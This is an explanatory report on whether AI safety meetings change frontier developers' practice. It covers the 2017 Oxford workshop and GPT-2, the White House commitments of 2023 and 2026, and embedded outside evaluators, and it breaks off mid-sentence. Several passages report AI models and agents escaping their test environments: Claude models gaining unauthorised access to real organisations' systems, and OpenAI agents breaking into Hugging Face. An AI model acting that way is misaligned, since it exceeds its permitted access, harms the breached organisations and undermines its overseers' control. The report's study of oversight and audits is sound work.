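# Do Summits, Workshops and Citizens' Panels Change What Frontier AI Developers Do About Safety?

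## How to tell whether a meeting changed a company's practice

Since 2017, governments, research institutes and AI companies have brought together scientists, executives, officials and members of the public to discuss how to make the most capable AI systems safe. They have met in closed specialist workshops, government summits and panels of citizens chosen by lot. These meetings have produced reports, pledges, draft rules and many recommendations, which the companies building the systems are mostly free to ignore. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most efforts to manage the risks as still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law. A meeting therefore matters largely through what it leads companies to do, which is hard for outsiders to establish.

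A *convening* is an organised meeting, or a series of them, in which people from several groups discuss a question and produce a result. On 29 September 2026, for example, President Trump gathered technology leaders at the White House (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The result was a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six AI companies signed, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

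A *frontier developer* is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or Anthropic, the maker of Claude. *Safety practice* is what such a company does to find and limit serious risks: how it tests and secures its models, which outsiders it lets check them, and when it holds back a release. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests for cases where a model had acted outside the test environment. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026).

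A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the nonprofit evaluator METR counted twelve companies with such a framework.

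### Four levels of uptake

The result of a meeting can travel four steps:

1. The organisers publish it.
2. A company pledges to follow it.
3. The company changes a written policy.
4. The company changes its practice.

Only the last step makes a model any safer, and it is the one that outsiders find hardest to see.

In an invented example, a workshop of biologists recommends that an independent laboratory should have four weeks with every new model before release, to test whether it helps people make pathogens. The organisers publish the recommendation, and the chief executive of a developer called Larch signs it on stage. Three months later, Larch adds a sentence to its safety framework saying it will seek outside testing for biological risk "where appropriate". Then a rival announces a launch date. Larch gives the laboratory five days with a version of the model that refuses most biological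 questions, and releases the model before the laboratory has written up its findings. In the model card, its report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, Larch writes that outside experts tested the model.

That statement is true, and Larch has followed the literal wording of its framework. Anyone counting publications, pledges and policies would record three successes, even though the biologists wanted four weeks with the model and got five days with something other than the model.

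Eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 had published no safety framework more than a year later, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Companies that do publish a framework don't always follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. It also found that most of the twelve companies it assessed hedge important actions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider", which makes those commitments difficult to break.

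*Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) applies an older version of these steps to the use of research. It surveyed Canadian social scientists about six stages, from sending results to practitioners to seeing practitioners apply them, and found that the main barrier was getting results to practitioners at all. A summit removes that barrier by putting executives in the room, so AI meetings should fail more often at later stages. The ladder also assumes that each stage builds on the one before, whereas a developer can improve its practice quietly, with no pledge or new document. Finally, the survey relied on researchers' own accounts of how far their work had travelled, which encourages generous answers. The same problem applies when organisers of AI meetings describe their own success.

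### What the company would have done anyway

A company may change its practice after a meeting without the meeting having caused the change. Landry and colleagues describe direct use of research as leading to decisions "that would not have been made otherwise", but nobody can observe what a company would have done without the meeting. This unobserved alternative is called the *counterfactual*, and it usually causes problems in one of three ways.

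Often the company was already doing what it promised. The first safety framework dates from September 2023, eight months before sixteen companies agreed in Seoul to publish one. That part of the pledge required little change from a company that already had a framework, but it may have mattered a good deal to one that didn't. Judging the pledge's effect therefore means working out what each company would have done without it. Comparisons between signatories have a similar problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that companies with high scores tended to be early signatories of the 2023 White House commitments. Signing early may have improved them, or the companies with the least to change may have signed first.

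A company's practice may also match a text because the company helped to write it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were all industry reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Their involvement matters little in that case, since independent writers had the final word and made no policy recommendations. But when the text is a pledge, a company that helps to draft it has a strong incentive to bargain it down to what it already does. Such a pledge can still be useful, because one developer's existing practice can become a new demand on its rivals.

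The third possibility is that a law or a scandal caused the change. Anthropic's search of its test records followed OpenAI's disclosure of a serious incident, which could explain the search without any meeting. Laws also now require what companies had pledged to do. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. An Illinois law of 2026, SB 315, adds a yearly independent audit. A company that improves its framework now may be responding to state law rather than to a summit.

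All three problems arose together in the autumn of 2026, over whether outside evaluators should work inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the early history. In March, METR ran a pilot inside Anthropic. Between May and July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got past the restrictions on OpenAI's internal tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, then went into OpenAI to investigate. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September.

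The White House accord followed on 29 September, and its signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and it cited both its own September pledge and the accord. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. It presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

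The White House meeting probably changed little at Anthropic, since the pilot and the pledge came first. Its effect on OpenAI is harder to judge. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, finds it plausible that the November agreements satisfy the accord, but argues that they fall short of what Altman had promised. If he is right, the meeting may have helped hold OpenAI to some commitments, or it may have given OpenAI an easier standard to cite, in which case its practice would have been better without the meeting.

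### Evidence that the meeting made the difference

Five kinds of evidence help to narrow the possibilities, and none is conclusive alone.

The order of events is the first thing to check because it can rule out influence. A meeting cannot have caused a policy that a company adopted before anyone had planned the meeting. The dates of the meeting and of its announcement both matter, because a company that knows a summit is coming may act early to have something to present.

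A second sign is that several companies publish the same kind of document in the weeks before a deadline set by a meeting, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but a yearly total can't separate the effects of the AI summit in Paris, the European Union's code of practice and SB 53, which all came that year. Even publication just before a deadline doesn't show whether anything in the documents was new to the companies' engineers.

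Distinctive wording that appears in both a meeting's result and a company's policy can be evidence that the meeting influenced the policy. The phrase "as appropriate" appears in the Seoul commitments and in the passages on outside evaluation that Charnock and colleagues quote from Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, but it is so common in legal writing that the match doesn't show influence. If Larch had copied the biologists' four weeks into its framework, that would have been stronger evidence.

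The company's own account of what it changed and why is another kind of evidence. Insiders know things outsiders don't, but they also choose whom to credit, as the different explanations from Anthropic and OpenAI show. An account deserves more weight when it names a specific change, and still more when the company gains nothing by sharing the credit.

The best evidence of a meeting's influence is that a company kept a commitment even when doing so delayed a launch or lost it a contract. Keeping many commitments when little was at stake is weaker evidence. xAI set specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyberattack skills. The final framework of August 2025 no longer contained them. Whatever the reason, xAI removed the thresholds just when they would have started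 to constrain it.

### Direct, conceptual and symbolic use

These tests work best when a company has acted on a particular recommendation. Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments use social research, thought such direct use was the exception. She wrote in 1979 that most studies officials commission to guide a decision "appear to come and go without leaving any discernible mark". Her article set out seven meanings of research use, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. Scholars now more often use three categories, which Landry and colleagues trace to other writers of the same period.

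*Direct* use, which the literature calls instrumental, occurs when a finding leads to a decision. For example, a workshop recommends a test for some kind of cyberattack, and a developer adds it. *Conceptual* use changes how people understand a problem without settling what they do about it. METR proposed the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and by late 2025 nine of the twelve published policies named capability levels that would call for new safeguards. The idea had spread, but each company still chose its own levels. Carrie Conaway, who has spent a career between research and policy, concludes from Weiss's earlier work that conceptual use is probably far more common than direct use.

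*Symbolic* use means citing a result to justify a position already taken. A developer does this if it decides on outside testing in the spring and then presents the decision in the autumn as a response to a summit. Weiss also described a tactical variety, in which an agency deflects criticism by pointing to the research it is funding. A developer can do the same by answering calls for regulation with a list of the summits it has attended. Daviter (2015), in *The political use of knowledge in the policy process*, thinks that scholars have taken too narrow a view of such politics, because rival bodies also use knowledge to claim authority over a decision. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, might cite a summit's report to argue that it, rather than the developer, should judge when a model is ready for release.

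Symbolic use can still have consequences. Altman's September pledge, whatever its motive, gave critics the standard by which they judged the November agreements.

Conceptual influence is also slow. Weiss, quoted by Daviter, estimated that decision makers might take five or ten years or more to respond to consistent evidence. The Bletchley Park summit took place three years ago, so it is too early to conclude that it has not affected how companies think. But an organiser with no visible results can always claim to have changed minds, and Landry and colleagues report the complaint that "conceptual" and "symbolic" can become catch-all categories. An organiser's claim is more credible when one can name the idea and trace it from the meeting into a company's documents.

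### What outsiders can see

Frameworks, model cards and release dates are public, but almost everything that happens between them is private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the details of how developers build, evaluate and safeguard their systems as "largely opaque to external stakeholders", and adds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that draws on private information. Most outside evaluators have tested models through an API, the connection that customers' software uses. They can question the model this way, but they learn little about whether anyone at the company reads the alarms from its monitoring systems, or who can stop a release.

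Some claims about AI meetings concern this hidden part. According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), the summits "empowered internal safety teams at AI companies". That may well be true, and it would be a real effect, but an argument won in a staff meeting leaves no public record. Checking the claim would take testimony from the people who were there. Documents can't replace that testimony because, as Stelling and colleagues concede, without independent audits outsiders can't tell a company with good practice and thin paperwork from one with poor practice and thorough paperwork.

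The inspections of 2026 gave outsiders limited access to the companies. Charnock and colleagues call METR's pilot at Anthropic the first assessment of its kind at a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. At OpenAI, investigators had six days. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

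OpenAI's November agreements allow evaluators more time, within limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the evaluators can establish it independently, though it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Even under these terms, outsiders can look and warn, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, but they cannot stop anything.

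Nobody carried out an inspection of this kind before March 2026. The evidence of what companies did after the 2023, 2024 and 2025 meetings consists of documents, release dates, external tests and accounts from people who worked there.

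## Expert workshops on misuse, outside testing and red lines

Before governments held summits on AI safety, researchers met in small workshops to work out what developers should do about misuse of their systems. The workshop with the clearest link to a company's later decision took place in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. Most of the 36 participants came from universities and nonprofits, but two worked at OpenAI, three at DeepMind, and one each at Google and Microsoft. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable.

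### From Oxford to GPT-2

The workshop led to a report a year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 26 authors from 14 institutions. AI researchers at the time normally published their results, their code and often the finished model. Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked whether researchers should keep doing so when the work could help criminals or propagandists. They suggested assessing the risks of some research before publication, sharing some results only with trusted organisations, and "central access", in which customers use a system over a network without receiving a copy. They offered these as ideas to investigate, and warned that companies should not use fears of misuse as cover for commercial secrecy.

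On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, but declined to publish the full version. The company gave misuse as its reason in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), including fake news, impersonation and spam. At first it published only a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with selected research groups.

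Several people who took part in the Oxford workshop or the 2018 report also contributed to OpenAI's statements on GPT-2. Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Brundage, three of the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, had also co-written the 2018 report, and Brundage had moved to OpenAI in between. Amanda Askell, who had attended the Oxford workshop from another organisation, had also joined OpenAI and co-wrote its May update. Allan Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, who had co-written the 2018 report too, commented on drafts of the announcement.

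OpenAI's announcement at the time is weaker evidence of influence. It does not name the 2018 report, but quotes OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what the company published, and points to debates over responsible publication in biotechnology and cybersecurity. The 2018 report had recommended learning from the same two fields, but they are obvious places to look. Outsiders did link the report to the announcement. One day later, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), on the website of the research group fast.ai, repeated the report's recommendation to bring more kinds of expert into publication decisions, and then made a case for releasing the model.

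OpenAI might well have held GPT-2 back without the workshop. When the report came out, the company wrote in *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) that it had spent the previous two years working on its internal policies, so that work began about a year before the Oxford workshop. OpenAI's staff also helped to write the report, so some of its ideas may have been theirs. The workshop probably did more to give the company options than to persuade it that misuse mattered. Sharing with selected partners closely resembles one of the report's suggestions, but releasing successively larger versions of a model is not on its list of ways to limit openness.

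OpenAI wanted other developers to follow its example. On the day of the announcement, Brundage said in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that researchers had withheld work before, but that it was new to give misuse openly as the reason and to try to make this a norm among AI labs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington explicitly adopted similar staged releases. The decision also led to a dinner in March 2019, which Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research*. Guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and debated whether to publish. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur" for starting this discussion.

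The delay gave researchers time to gather some evidence. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Automatic detectors caught machine-written text with an accuracy in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a working system might need 99.9% or more. OpenAI wrote that the reader results made it generally more cautious about releasing language models, yet it published the full model three months later. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. By withholding such a model, one company could delay its spread by a few months at most.

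Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. It concludes that attempts to change how the field shares its work had "some minor successes" but made slow progress overall. The approach that lasted was central access. OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an API, and the leading American developers still sell access to their strongest models this way, while several Chinese developers publish theirs for anyone to download. The 2018 report deserves little credit for this, because it described central access as a commercial arrangement that was already emerging, and a company that wants to charge for a model has good reason to keep the only copy.

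### Red teaming, bounties and audits

Brundage and Avin also helped lead the next project, which began with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. Ten of its 35 participants had been at Oxford. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether any organisation followed its own. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) therefore looked for ways to make a developer's claims *verifiable*, meaning precise enough that evidence could show them to be false. The report had 59 authors, including ten at OpenAI and five at Google.

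Four of its ten recommendations concerned how companies organise their safety work. One was *red teaming*, in which people look for flaws in a system by thinking like an attacker. Another was to pay *bounties* to outsiders who report faults.

| Practice | Request in 2020 | What already existed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Run exercises and share methods and tools | Dedicated teams at a growing number of labs | Routine inside companies; METR has also attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring |
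| Bounties | Pilot payments for reports of bias and safety faults | Bounties for ordinary software flaws | Anthropic and OpenAI have paid for ways around their models' safeguards |
| Outside audits | Set up a task force to study methods and funding | Early designs for internal audits | Assessors work inside Anthropic and OpenAI; Illinois has legislated for yearly audits |
| Incident reports | Share more, including through joint channels | A pilot database of publicly known incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed serious cases themselves |

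All four practices are more common now than in 2020, but the workshop contributed much more to the spread of some than others.

The case that the 2020 report led companies to adopt red teaming is weak. The report noted that a growing number of labs already had red teams. The method came from military and computer security practice, and the 2018 report had also recommended it. The 2020 report added a proposal that red teamers from different companies form a professional community, publish their best methods and study cases together. A company that tests its own models in private has adopted only what many labs were already doing.

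The proposal for bounties is more likely to have influenced companies, because the authors found no formal process for paying outsiders who reported safety problems in AI systems. In 2024 Anthropic began paying people to find ways around its safeguards, and in 2025 OpenAI ran a similar scheme for biological misuse. But four or five years is a long time for a recommendation to take effect, especially since the companies' security staff already knew about bounties. Software firms had paid out many millions of dollars through them by 2020, as the authors noted in support of their proposal, so an AI company could easily have copied the idea from those firms.

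The 2020 workshop report recommended only a task force on audits, because nobody had settled how to audit an AI system or who should pay. Apart from METR's pilot in March, the outside assessments of 2026 followed the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which is a much more immediate cause than the workshop. The workshop's ideas may still have contributed through people such as Elizabeth Barnes, one of the report's OpenAI authors, who later founded METR. But her own work on evaluating models is an equally plausible source.

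The companies were slowest to share incidents. As Brundage and colleagues explained in 2020, a company that reports its own failure bears the embarrassment, while everyone who learns from the report benefits, including competitors. They proposed that a neutral third party collect reports under confidentiality agreements and remove the names. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases under their own names and chose what to include. Naming the company is more open than the proposal, but outsiders can't tell how complete the disclosures are.

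### Protection for uninvited testers

A red team works for the company, and a bounty covers only the faults the company has offered to pay for. People who test a model uninvited have less protection. Trying to make a model misbehave often breaks its terms of use, so a researcher who finds a dangerous fault this way may lose their account or face a legal threat. In 2024, researchers published an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith testers from both.

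A later workshop expanded the request into a scheme, which Longpre and colleagues set out in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and asked developers to open reporting programmes with legal protection for those who use them. They also wanted a shared system for passing reports between companies, because a method that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

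The 2026 agreements meet a different need, because they cover testers whom the company chose, on terms it agreed in advance. These testers, METR and Apollo Research, can see far more inside a company than any uninvited tester could. But Apollo's contract with OpenAI does nothing for an academic who finds a fault from outside. Both companies pointed to the White House accord, not the letter or the workshop, as the origin of these agreements.

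Invited and uninvited testers find different things. A team with inside access can check whether anyone responds to an alarm. Thousands of strangers can try far more ways of misusing a model than six people can, and they don't need to please the developer to keep a contract.

### The scientists' meetings

Other meetings were meant to produce agreement among eminent scientists about AI as a whole. In January 2017, a month before the Oxford workshop, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, gathered researchers at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. The meeting produced 23 principles. The one most relevant to developers' safety practice was that they should cooperate so that competition would not lead them to cut corners on safety.

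It is hard to name a company policy that this principle would rule out, since a developer that rushes a release can sincerely say that it cut no corners. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues mentioned the Asilomar principles as an example of building consensus, but warned that people can read such principles in various ways and that agreement on them can hide deeper disputes. The principles may have made it more respectable for researchers to talk about long-term risks, but no particular safety practice can be traced to them.

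The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023, bring together senior scientists from China and the West. At the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, 24 experts signed a statement on "red lines" for AI, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The red lines covered AI systems that copy or improve themselves and the development of weapons of mass destruction, according to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024), as well as cyberattacks, according to Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify 'red lines' to prevent AI existential risks*.

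Developers' safety frameworks cover some of the same subjects, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. But the first framework appeared in September 2023, a month before the series began and six months before the Beijing meeting, so the scientists can't have inspired the idea. They may have reinforced it at companies that wrote their frameworks later.

A red line marks something that should not happen at all, whereas a threshold in a company's framework marks the point at which the company needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, the company can build a model that crosses the biological threshold and release it with sufficient safeguards. A developer can therefore follow its framework and still build a system with a capability that the scientists wanted no system to have.

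AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the Beijing statement as applying primarily to governments rather than developers. The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, discussed enforcement. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes the meeting's proposal for international agreements under which national AI safety authorities would commit to registering models and disclosing information about them. A fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which is close to the conduct the Beijing signatories had wanted to prevent. The investigators came in with OpenAI's permission and under limits it set.

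The Singapore Consensus aimed more modestly to agree on which safety problems researchers should work on. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from companies, took part in the conference behind it on 26 April 2025. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists its sources, which include the *International AI Safety Report* and research agendas from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If one of these companies now works on a problem that the Consensus recommends, it may be continuing with its own plan. In August 2026 the organisers issued a second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose contributors include staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and of Shanghai AI Lab. That breadth could help governments decide what to fund, but the Consensus sets no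 conditions on when a company may release a model.

### Authors inside the companies

One explanation for this uneven record is that workshops change a company's practice when their authors work there or later move there. The GPT-2 case fits this explanation well. The Beijing statement also seems to fit, since Bengio, Hinton and Yao all worked outside the developers. But the statement was also addressed to governments, so comparing the two cases can't separate the effect of who wrote it from the effect of what it asked for.

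Other cases fit less well. DeepMind sent more people to the Oxford workshop than OpenAI did, but the only response to GPT-2 that OpenAI credits to DeepMind is a public discussion of publication norms. Ten OpenAI authors signed the 2020 report, yet the company did not let outside assessors in until 2026. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI sent nobody to the workshop, but they adopted staged release within months because they had seen OpenAI do it.

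How easy the measure was to adopt explains more of this. Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that defences would succeed where they needed little new coordination and suited companies' existing incentives. Holding back GPT-2 met both conditions. OpenAI needed nobody's agreement, and it lost no sales because it would otherwise have released the model for free. The decision also drew a lot of press attention. Audits and incident reports, by contrast, expose a company's secrets and failures, and having sympathetic authors on staff did not remove that drawback.

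Insiders probably did affect the form of OpenAI's decision. Brundage and Askell had worked on publication norms before they joined, and a company without such people might have withheld the model without explanation, or not thought to share it with outside researchers. But OpenAI hired Brundage after its staff had written a report with him, and the company had been working on its policies since about 2016. His hiring may have been as much a result of the company's interest in misuse as a cause of it.

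## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

The researchers who met in Oxford and San Francisco could only make recommendations, but a president can summon chief executives and expect most to come. The White House has twice used such meetings to get voluntary written commitments from the leading American developers. President Biden's administration secured eight in 2023, and President Trump's secured four in 2026.

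### Three rounds of signatures

In May 2023, Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress the companies' responsibility for the safety of their products. At the companies' request, the White House held a further meeting on cybersecurity threats. Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco in June, and Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July. The administration also consulted 20 foreign governments on the commitments. On 21 July, seven companies announced the commitments at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists these meetings but does not name the people who drafted the text.

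Eight more companies signed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) records.

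The wording changed between the first two rounds. In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any yet released. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excluded every model no more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4. When the seven companies signed, those promises therefore covered no model that anybody could use. A company behind the leaders could have kept releasing models for years without the promises applying to any of them.

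The September text closed that gap by comparing each company's new models with its own best one. It also added a qualification that companies would do their red teaming "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations" (White House, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, 2023). Several of the September signatories, such as IBM and Salesforce, handle other businesses' data under contract, so they may have asked for this qualification.

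Both sides described the pledges as temporary. The companies intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues, according to OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, and the administration called them a bridge to government action. Biden planned to replace the pledges with federal policy and signed an executive order on AI that October, but the pledges have outlasted it. Trump rescinded the order, and Congress has not agreed on a law to replace it.

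### Eight promises, thirty questions

Jennifer Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check of the 2023 pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, and answered each one for all 16 signatories. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024.

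| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release, using inside and outside red teams | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and suitable uses | 7 | 64% |
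| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

Some of these points were easy to earn. Eight of the companies made no audio or image models, and the researchers gave them full marks for labelling such content because there was nothing to label. Without those four automatic points, Anthropic's score would fall from 24 out of 30 (80%) to 20 out of 26 (77%). All 16 signatories also earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing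 non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

### How the researchers scored model weights

A model's *weights* are its learned parameters, and anyone who copies them has the model. In the third commitment, the companies promised to protect the weights they had not released. Wang and colleagues took three phrases from that commitment and made each into a question:

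1. Does the company keep and work with the weights in a suitably secure environment?
2. Does it run a programme to detect threats from insiders?
3. Does it limit access to the weights to people whose jobs require it?

Anthropic got a yes on the first question because it had described specific protections, including controls that require two people to act together. It got a yes on the second because its safety framework mentioned an insider risk programme. It got a no on the third because the framework discussed tools for managing access but did not specify that they restricted access to the weights. Anthropic therefore scored two out of three, or 67%.

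Microsoft and OpenAI also scored 67%, for describing a secure environment and access controls but no insider programme. Amazon and Google each got one point, and the other eleven companies got none. Together the 16 companies earned 8 of a possible 48 points, which gives the average of 17%. (The paper is inconsistent here. Its results section gives 23%, a figure that credits Palantir with all three points, although the text also lists Palantir among the companies with zero.)

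Anthropic missed a point because the researchers found no sentence ruling out that any employee could steal Claude. Few people would conclude from this that any employee could. Anthropic's point for its insider programme has the same weakness, since it rests on a mention in a policy and does not show whether the programme would detect a theft.

### What the scores cannot show

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what companies disclosed. The companies promised to publish something only in the sixth commitment, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored badly. Secrecy can be sensible, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights might help someone steal them. But a company that wrote generously about itself could score well without any outside check.

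Vague promises made scoring harder. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about three-quarters. Much of the disagreement came from phrases such as "protecting children". Meta received credit on that item for working with child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers were stricter elsewhere. Meta said it had shared information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bounty programme for software flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

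The study could not show what the pledge had changed, even if it measured practice in December 2024 perfectly. Nobody had scored the companies the same way before July 2023, and the study had no comparison group of companies that never signed. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten signatories. Membership helped a company earn up to two points, which accounts for about seven of the 33 percentage points between the groups. Most of the remaining gap probably exists because the members build the most capable models and have more safety staff to write about. The signatories had promised to establish or join a body like the Forum, but that promise probably described something its founders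 already meant to do. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum within a week of signing, so they must have been planning it while the White House was settling the text.

The bounties are better evidence of influence. In July 2023 the companies promised bounties, contests or prizes for people who disclosed weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour by models. Anthropic started its bounty scheme the following year. The San Francisco workshop had also proposed bounties, but a company can ignore a suggestion from researchers more easily than a promise its own executives made at the White House. Anthropic also tracks its voluntary commitments on a public page that matches each one to what it has done. Still, Anthropic might have started the scheme without the pledge, and only four of the 16 signatories had earned the point for new bounties by the end of 2024.

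The pledge was weakest on what should happen after a test. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, noted that the companies had not said how red-team results would affect decisions to release a model. The companies also had not promised to give outside experts the final version of a model rather than an earlier one. Larch, the invented developer that gave biologists five days with a restricted model, could have signed the 2023 commitments and kept its promise on outside testing.

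### The accord of September 2026

The second White House pledge followed a run of incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed such cases by September 2026. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea for an accord came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he talked with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, when they sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and sent round a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump on 29 September. Huang and administration officials reportedly helped to shape the text.

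Companies that sign the accord agree to set up four layers of control over their frontier models, which Mascellino describes:

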